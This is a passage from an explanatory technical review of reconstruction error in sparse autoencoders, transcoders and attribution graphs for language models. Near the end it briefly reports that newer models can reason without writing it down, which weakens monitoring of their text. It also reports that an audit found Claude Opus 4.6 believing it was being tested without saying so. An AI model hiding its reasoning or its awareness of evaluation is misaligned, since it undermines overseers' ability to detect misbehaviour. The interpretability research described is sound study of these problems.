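| Second | 2d₂ | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 3d₁ + 2d₂ | 13 | 13 |

Applying a to the whole activation gives the same numbers if all other features are perpendicular to these two. In a real model, the strengths vary and the directions are only roughly perpendicular, so the prediction is approximate.

The second regression is harder because it has to predict the direction of the error as well as its size. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, with less explained for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features. Shrinkage alone doesn't account for this result, although Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If B only restored the missing length, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation and their cosine similarity would be 1, but it was only about 0.5.

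Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx, linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. The nonlinear part's share of the activation's total variance is roughly

nonlinear FVU ≈ FVU × (1 − share of the error predicted)

In the middle layers, this quantity hardly changed with the size of the dictionary, provided the number of active features stayed the same. These invented numbers illustrate the pattern:

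| | FVU | Share predicted | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary | 0.30 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Large dictionary | 0.20 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The larger dictionary reduces only the linear error. Engels and colleagues saw the same on individual tokens. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, but they had too few SAEs with comparable settings to be sure.

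For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they extended these trends to larger dictionaries. The total error levels off above the nonlinear part, which gives a split into three. Suppose that in the example the total error levels off at 0.18. The large dictionary's error of 0.20 then consists of

- 0.02 from absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn
- 0.03 of linear error that remains at any size
- 0.15 of nonlinear error.

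The split between error from absent features and the remaining linear error depends entirely on where the curve levels off as SAEs get larger, and nobody has trained an SAE large enough to observe that point.

To explain why the parts behave differently, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of features plus a dense part, which no small set of directions can describe. The error would then have three sources:

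error = absent features + dense part + introduced error

Introduced error arises when an SAE gets the strength or direction of a learned feature wrong. They suspect that the linear error is mostly absent features and the dense part, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

They tested this on artificial activations for which they knew the answer. They took an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known features, and passed them through the same SAE again after deleting some of its features. Adding random noise to the input imitated a dense part, and adding it to the output imitated introduced error. The correlations show how well their method told the two apart:

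| | Estimated dense part | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method therefore works if activations resemble these reconstructions. It failed on sums of random vectors, where the supposedly constant part changed with the number of deleted features even without noise. Engels and colleagues think random vectors lack some structure that real features have. It is uncertain whether actual activations are similar enough to the reconstructions, and the idea that the SAE introduces the nonlinear error remains a hypothesis.

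### Tests of the two parts

If the linear error contains more missing features than the nonlinear error, a new SAE should learn it more easily. Engels and colleagues took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. They also had a language model describe the new features and use the descriptions to predict where each feature would be active. These predictions were about five percentage points better for the features from the linear error.

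Both differences are in the expected direction but small. More than half of the linear error's variance also remained unexplained, which is a lot if that error consists mainly of ordinary features that the first SAE had no room for. Some of those features may have been too rare to learn from the roughly 100 million training tokens, or the dense part may be large.

Next, the researchers inserted the reconstruction into the model plus one part of the error at a time. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. The nonlinear error therefore affects predictions, but it need not contain anything the model computes. For example, if an SAE gives a feature a strength of 5 instead of 4, adding the error back improves predictions by correcting the mistake, even though the model never had a separate component with a strength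 of −1.

Engels and colleagues tested whether a better choice of features would reduce the introduced error. They replaced the SAE's encoder, which chooses all the active features in one step, with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches the same dictionary for a better combination. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed, which suggests that poor choices by the encoder are not the main source of the nonlinear error. The error may instead come from the directions in the dictionary, or from something in the activations that no sparse combination can reproduce.

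Finally, they tried to predict the error in layer 20 from SAEs on the components that feed into it. These SAEs' features predicted between 6% and 10% of the total error and between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so features found elsewhere in the model can account for a small part of what an SAE misses. The layer 20 SAE's own output predicted about 50% of the nonlinear error, partly because calculating that error involves subtracting the SAE's output from the activation.

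### Why predictable error need not be a mechanism

The linear error need not reflect a hidden mechanism, even though a simple formula predicts so much of it. The formula takes the activation as its input, and the activation already contains everything that the SAE left out. Suppose ten directions in the residual stream contain only random noise, and the SAE ignores them. The error in those directions is exactly the activation's component along them, so a matrix predicts it perfectly even though there is nothing to discover. An SAE that returned 90% of every activation would also have a perfectly predictable error, one tenth of the activation, without missing any features.

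The regression shows that the SAE keeps failing in the same directions. That is useful for designing better SAEs, and Engels and colleagues suggest adding a separate channel for dense directions. But the matrix for Gemma 2 9B has about 12.8 million entries, so it is hardly an explanation by itself. To claim a mechanism, researchers would also have to find out what the directions represent and show by intervention that particular later components respond to them.

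Nonlinear error can still have structure. If an SAE distorted one feature only when another was present, the error could depend on the product of the two features' strengths. The regression could miss this error even though it has a short description. If the model had computed the same product and stored it in the residual stream, a linear map could recover it. The regression separates errors by whether a linear formula predicts them, which is only loosely related to whether a mechanism produces them.

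### Massive activations and the variance that remains

All these shares also depend on the total variance, which a single direction can dominate. Delisle and Tan trace this dominance to massive activations, a few extremely large values that some early MLP layers write at certain positions, often the first token. These values turn the positions into attention sinks, which many heads attend to regardless of the text's content. The values lie mostly along the first principal component, the direction with the most variance.

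Let w be that direction's share of the variance, and call the variance in all other directions content variance. The total FVU is then a weighted average:

total FVU = w × FVU along the first component + (1 − w) × content FVU

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes:

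content FVU ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor 1 ÷ (1 − w) is about 890, so SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance still missed a third of the content variance. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on every model Delisle and Tan measured.

Qwen is an extreme case, but the correction is also large for several other models. The last column follows from the formula:

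| Model | Variance along the first component | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 890 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | about 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | about 28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | about 4.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | about 3.3 |

These ratios apply to SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on unnormalized activations. Among published SAEs, the ratio depends heavily on how developers prepared the activations. The median was 98.8 for Qwen Scope, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, it was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 after Gao and colleagues' normalization. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, it was between 1.02 and 1.05, so massive activations can't explain much of the error that Engels and colleagues studied.

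The dominant direction also distorts which features look important. An SAE can reconstruct it with one feature that points along it, or with several that point only partly along it and whose other components cancel. In two dimensions, with the dominant direction horizontal, two such features might contribute

(5, 1) + (5, −1) = (10, 0)

The reconstruction is perfect, but ablating the first feature leaves (5, −1), which lacks half of the dominant signal and has a vertical component of −1 that the original activation never had. Delisle and Tan tested which of these two changes does the harm. In four models, removing only the components outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing whole features. These features therefore measured as important mainly because removing them upset a cancellation that the SAE had created.

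There are many ways to produce such a cancellation, and each training run results in a different one. In the five most affected models, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same activations, compared with at most about 27 expected among 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who selected features by ablation effect would therefore mostly be studying features specific to one training run.

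Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAEs and added it back to the reconstructions. In all the models with this problem, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in other runs. The content error also fell, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for three of the models had used about 63 of their 64 active features to reconstruct the dominant direction.

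A reduction of 33.9% brings Qwen's content FVU from 33% to about 22%. A third of the hidden error was therefore avoidable without a larger dictionary or more active features, but most of it remained. Another method, whitening, rescales the activations so that their variance is more even across directions. It lowered Qwen's content error by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. A researcher who looked only at the total error would have rejected this dictionary, even though it reconstructed most of the model's directions better.

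### Features that a medical dictionary finds

Training an SAE on a narrow subject is a more direct test of whether the error contains learnable features. The dictionary then needs fewer features for unrelated text and has room for rarer ones. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on text covering many subjects.

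At similar sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance. They also preserved more of the model's performance when O'Neill and colleagues replaced its activations with the SAEs' reconstructions. The medical features were more specific, and included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope features that the researchers list for comparison include ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of "get". Descriptions written by a language model also predicted the activity of the medical features better.

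This fits Olah's argument about coffee shops. O'Neill and colleagues cite a similar case in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60% of them. If an SAE of the same size reconstructs medical text better after training on medicine, some of the general SAE's error on that text must have been structure that an SAE can learn.

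The 15% to 20% is not an estimate of how much of all dark matter consists of missing features. Medical exam questions are narrow and fairly uniform, and the researchers put every example into the same format. An SAE trained on such text has an advantage on it partly because the SAE can adapt to common phrases and layouts. One would expect the researchers' dictionaries to reconstruct other text worse, but they did not test this.

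O'Neill and colleagues also repeated the regressions of Engels and colleagues. Linear regression predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, which supports the idea that the linear error contains features the SAEs failed to learn. They report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs but also describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because they define this FVU as a share of the activations' total variance. The safer conclusion is that nonlinear error makes up a larger share of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's.

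O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its subject requires. Their results don't show this, because the medical SAEs still left some error, and a lower FVU can't show that a dictionary is complete. A missing feature for a rare disease that appears in a handful of questions would add as little to the average error as a missing feature for a coffee shop does in general text.

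### Curved and multidimensional features

A larger or more specialized dictionary helps only if single directions are the right units. Olah's contribution to the same Anthropic update separates two claims that researchers often combine under the name of linear representation:

- Each feature is one direction, and only its strength varies.
- Features add up, and making a feature stronger lengthens its vector without changing what it means.

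A model can add features together and vary their strength even if some of them aren't one-dimensional. For example, it might represent the time of the week as a point on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. This feature would occupy a plane instead of a line. Engels and colleagues cite evidence of circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. The circles in the modular addition models are a simpler example, since researchers know exactly what the models use them for.

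An SAE has to represent a circle with several feature directions placed around it. If only one feature can be active at a time and eight directions are evenly spaced, the nearest direction is up to 22.5 degrees off, and the error averages 5% of the squared length. With 16 directions, the average falls to 1.3%. If two neighboring features can be active together, they reproduce every point on the circle exactly, but this uses one more of the limited number of active features. A circle can therefore show up as reconstruction error, or as a family of apparently separate features with no error.

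Higher-dimensional curves make noise harder to identify. Nearby points on a curve have similar vectors, so a model that needs to distinguish them may bend the curve into additional dimensions. Olah warns that a researcher who sees a clean curve in the few directions with the most variance may dismiss the other directions as noise, although the model could need them to distinguish the points.

It is unknown how much of the error in current SAEs comes from such shapes. Delisle and Tan cite 2026 work on concept manifolds by Bhalla and colleagues, and the earlier work on circles, for the argument that some structure in models is hard to describe with sparse linear features. In their own experiments, SAEs with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained. Curved features could contribute to this, but so could missing features and dense noise, and the FVU does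 not distinguish between them. Researchers could separate these explanations by letting a dictionary include planes or curves and comparing it on new text with an equally large dictionary of single directions. If the error comes from missing features or noise, adding planes or curves should make little difference.

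## Error terms inside feature circuits and attribution graphs

Later layers of a model receive the whole activation, including whatever a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. Researchers who build circuits from SAE features therefore keep the reconstruction error in the circuit as an error node, which adds the missing vector back so that the circuit's values still match the model's. They can then study the error directly by removing an error node, swapping it for one from another prompt, or tracing what it influences.

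### Verb agreement with and without error nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B choose between singular and plural verbs. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", even though the nearest noun is plural. They applied SAEs to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and treated each feature and each SAE error at each token position as a separate node.

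To find the nodes that matter, they used pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, and scored the model by the difference in log-probability between the two verb forms:

indirect effect = score on the first prompt with the node's value from the second − score on the first prompt

Running the model once for each node would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

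indirect effect ≈ gradient × (value on the second prompt − value on the first)

If a feature has strength 1 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and the score rises by 0.4 per unit of strength, the estimated effect is 0.8. The same formula works for error nodes, with vectors in place of single numbers. The circuit included every feature or error node whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold.

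Feature circuits with about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, and those with about 500 explained most of Gemma's. Neuron circuits needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 neurons, respectively, to explain half. This comparison favors the feature circuits, because an error node is a vector (2,304 numbers in Gemma), while a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore also scored the feature circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP layers reduced performance moderately, but removing those for the residual stream severely limited the performance that a circuit of any size could reach.

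Some of that difference is expected. An MLP layer's error contains only what the SAE missed in that layer's output, whereas a residual stream error can contain anything that earlier layers wrote and the SAE missed. Removing the residual stream error at every layer forces the entire computation through a series of imperfect reconstructions.

Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model in place. Ablating just a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even when all the errors stayed. The model needs both the features and the errors, and the errors don't seem to contain a complete second mechanism for verb agreement that could work without the features.

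The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand were smaller. For subject-verb agreement across a clause like "that the managers like", the Gemma circuit had 223 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its features detect the subject's number, and others mark the end of the clause and help carry that number to the verb. This is a plausible algorithm, but about four-fifths of the performance depends on nodes outside the circuit.

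### Restoring features after removing the errors

Later researchers tried to find out why Gemma needs the error terms. They used prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where a plural verb should follow. Across all prompts, a circuit with about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83, but this average included extreme scores from prompts on which the model hardly preferred either verb form. On the one-third of prompts where the model had a clear preference, the average was only 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

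In the circuit that Marks and colleagues had published, a chain of error nodes ran through many layers at the last word. The later group suspected that the model builds a feature for plural subjects in several steps and completes it in layer 18. SAEs in earlier layers might have no features for the unfinished steps, which would then end up in the error. The researchers tested this as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the strength of its SAE features at the last word.
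2. Run it again, but replace the residual stream errors at that word with their averages in all layers except the last two.
3. During this second run, set the most important features in a few layers back to their recorded strengths.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance returns.

Without step 3, faithfulness was 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised it to about 0.8, while restoring features only in layers 16 and 17 did little. The researchers concluded that the model can't compute certain later features without the errors, and that losing those features causes most of the damage. Their initial idea of a single important feature was too simple.

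The experiment is better evidence about which parts of the model the damage passes through than about what the errors contain. Step 3 gives the model the results of the computation that the missing errors would have supported. If researchers had instead damaged the early layers with random vectors, restoring the right features later might have helped just as much. Repeating the experiment with random damage of the same size would show whether removing the errors has a different effect.

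A commenter on the work proposed a more mundane explanation. A reconstruction without its error may be unlike any activation the later MLP layers received in training. Those layers might then fail to compute the later features even if the error contained no information about the sentence. This explanation would be most plausible if the damage came from nonlinear error, which may consist mainly of the SAE's own mistakes.

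The researchers replied that the errors do contain information about the sentence. Replacing an error node with its value from the other prompt pushed the model towards the other verb form, which unusual geometry alone would not explain. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection but thought both explanations could be partly right.

Even the swapping result doesn't require an undiscovered feature. Suppose a known feature for plural subjects has a true strength of 5 on the plural prompt and 0 on the singular one, but the SAE gives it a strength of 4 on the plural prompt. The error then contains the missing 1. Transferring this error to the singular prompt adds some of the plural direction and favors the plural verb, although the SAE already had the feature and only underestimated its strength.

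Two further tests also have more than one explanation. Removing the errors from a few neighboring early layers did little harm, but removing them from layers 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. The errors in these layers may contain an important computation, or the distortions from eight successive reconstructions may have added up. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to read various facts from the errors. These classifiers at first did better on the errors than on the complete activations, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained them by logistic regression, so it probably came from poor training settings.

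The commenter suggested testing linear and nonlinear error separately. If restoring only the linear part brought back most of the performance, missing features would become a more likely explanation. Researchers would still need to identify those features and show that they work on other sentences.

### Attribution graphs and their scores

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a method for explaining a model's output on a single prompt and applies it to an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reproducing an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

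Replacing every MLP layer with these predictions gives what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Its mistakes build up from layer to layer. The best version for the 18-layer model had the same top prediction as the original on about half of the test prompts. (They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases.)

For a given prompt, they then make a local replacement model that corrects these mistakes:

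actual MLP output = transcoder's prediction + error

They add the error back at every layer and position, and hold all attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly by construction, so even a very bad transcoder would match, but with larger errors.

An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model influence each other. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and the strength of a connection is

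source's activation × weight from the source to the target

In an attribution graph, the connections into a feature add up to its input, so researchers can see exactly how much of that input came from errors. They can't trace those errors any further back, because error nodes have no incoming connections and, in Ameisen and colleagues' words, "pop out of nowhere". Error nodes in sparse feature circuits do have incoming connections, so researchers can ask which features drive them.

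The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million. To measure how much this matters in a graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all connections and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. They then compute two scores:

completeness = average share of a node's input that comes from tokens or features, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more

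replacement = share of all influence on the output that starts at tokens instead of error nodes

(This completeness is a different measure from the one that Wang and colleagues defined for the indirect object circuit.) Consider a chain in which a token influences feature A, A influences feature B, and B influences the output. If each step also receives 20% of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.80. But only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 of the influence on the output goes back to the token, so the replacement score is 0.51. These are the scores for one example prompt:

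| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete at each step, so the large difference in their replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. The average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders, but these lengths come from a different prompt, so they allow only a rough check. With them, the chain calculation gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the reported scores.

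Neither score measures faithfulness. If one error node adds 2.0 to a logit and another subtracts 2.0, both count as influence even though they cancel. A replacement score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that features supply 61% of the logit.

The graphs are also too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count the pruned nodes as errors. In a graph for an invented acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. At the default setting, which keeps 55 nodes, much of the unexplained part comes from pruning the graph to make it readable.

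On unusual prompts, errors can hide nearly all of the relevant computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features came from. They think the transcoder performed poorly because the prompt was so unlike its training text. The model presumably recognized something in the scrambled words, so the error nodes probably conceal a mechanism. The transcoder's average score on ordinary text would not reveal this failure.

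### Why frozen attention leaves no error

An attribution graph can also omit a mechanism without an error node to mark the gap. The method treats attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". An induction head can do this by finding the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. Suppose the head gives 90% of its attention to the first "Sally", and full attention would add 2.0 to that word's logit. The graph contains a connection with weight 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. This accounts for the head's whole contribution, leaving nothing for an error node. But the graph doesn't explain why the head's attention is 0.9, which depends on the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

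The graph includes the head's value but leaves out the query and the key, which were the hardest parts of induction to explain in Redwood Research's small model.

The omission is worse for multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered B mainly because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Searching by hand, the researchers found three features that respond to correct options, and interventions showed that these features were important for the answer. The researchers could only guess how the features direct attention.

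One way to fill this gap is to break down the attention score itself. If the query and the key are both sums of features, then

attention score = sum over all pairs of (query feature's strength × key feature's strength × weight for that pair)

This would show, for example, that a feature for "the current word is Aunt" combines with one for "the previous word was Aunt". But with about 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Errors also compound. If features supplied 80% of the signal on each side and errors the rest, pairs of features would account for only 64% of the score. Ameisen and colleagues add that several heads may share one function, so even a good explanation of one head could mislead. They suggest training a replacement for the attention layers as well.

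Inactive features cause a similar problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, this suppression is an important part of the explanation, but the default graph omits it because it includes only active features. The researchers found the suppression by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

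### Low error with a different mechanism

A transcoder may also predict a layer's output accurately while computing it differently than the layer does. Olah (2025) constructed an example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which he presents as preliminary. This is less of a problem for SAEs, because researchers use them to describe what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder is supposed to describe a computation.

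The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number x it needs two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons as its features. Olah then repeated one particular input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. The ordinary solution needs three active features for this input. Since training penalizes active features, the transcoder can do better with a single feature that recognizes the whole input. In simplified form, it adds

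ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated input, this gives 3 − 2 = 1 in all three places, which is correct. If the other features are off, the reconstruction error is zero. On most other inputs the first three numbers don't add up to more than 2, so the special feature is off and the ordinary ones do the work.

Changing the first number from 1 to 0.9 reveals the difference. The original layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because the special feature falls to 0.9 and lowers all three outputs. An attribution graph for the repeated input would falsely show each output depending on all three numbers, with no reconstruction error to indicate the problem.

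In Olah's experiment, a feature of this kind appeared when the repeated input made up 5% of the data. Whether it formed depended on the input's frequency multiplied by the strength of the training penalty on active features. Language models do memorize some texts, so a feature for one particular text is a mistake only if the model itself has no such feature, and we can't tell from the reconstruction error whether it does.

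Olah removed the false feature by adding a training penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how each output responds to small changes in each input. At the repeated input, the original layer's table for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the false feature fills all nine places with ones. Some ordinary features remained slightly distorted after the penalty was added. Olah doesn't recommend a perfect match for language models, because he expects their Jacobians to contain side effects of storing several features in the same neurons.

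Some evidence suggests that real transcoders also use different mechanisms from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better but did not make the effects more alike, and appeared to make them slightly less alike. The researchers suspect that frozen normalization explains much of the difference in the size of the effects, so the features may not account for all of the mismatch.

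Their comparison of cross-layer and separate transcoders raises the same concern. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this to a few features in the first layer. Skipping steps makes the graph easier to read and improves its replacement score, but if the model goes through those steps, the graph with the better score describes the model's mechanism less accurately.

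Olah points out that this is limited, because transcoders have to match the model's activations after each layer and not just its final output. Interventions also support many of the individual claims in the graphs. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. This correlation makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses, but it is too low to justify accepting a connection without testing it.

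### Neurons, text descriptions and a change of priorities

Researchers outside Anthropic can make attribution graphs, including error nodes, with the open-source program *circuit-tracer*. Some researchers now want to avoid learned substitutes altogether. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons looked incomprehensible mostly because of weak tools and avoidable design problems in earlier networks. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function when their positive and negative activations are considered separately.

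Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this approach at the AI company Goodfire on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its main MLP layers raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Because neurons are the model's own units, this method has no reconstruction error, but it still leaves out the weak activations and whatever researchers fail to understand about the strong ones. Tigges and colleagues used written descriptions to simulate how strongly neurons fire. Where neurons fire strongly, these simulations undid 73% as much of the damage from ablating a neuron as the best possible simulation would have.

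This does not fit easily with Ameisen and colleagues' results, in which both types of transcoder did much better than neurons with weak activations set to zero. The two groups studied different models and measured different things, so the results may not conflict. A 2.9% rise in loss may also be more serious than it sounds, just as the seemingly small damage from OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE corresponded to a large cut in training compute.

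Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of complete explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand all of a model's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable parts, but now gives priority to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text may no longer be enough to catch misbehavior. Another is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in particular incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

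Some newer tools translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This method also leaves a reconstruction error, and its training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Anthropic has also improved a tool that lists the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers, partly by filtering out activations that give poor readings.

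An investigator can use these tools to find out why a model took a particular action without explaining the rest of the network. But the investigation fails if the cause lies in the part they leave out, as it probably did for the scrambled request for malware.
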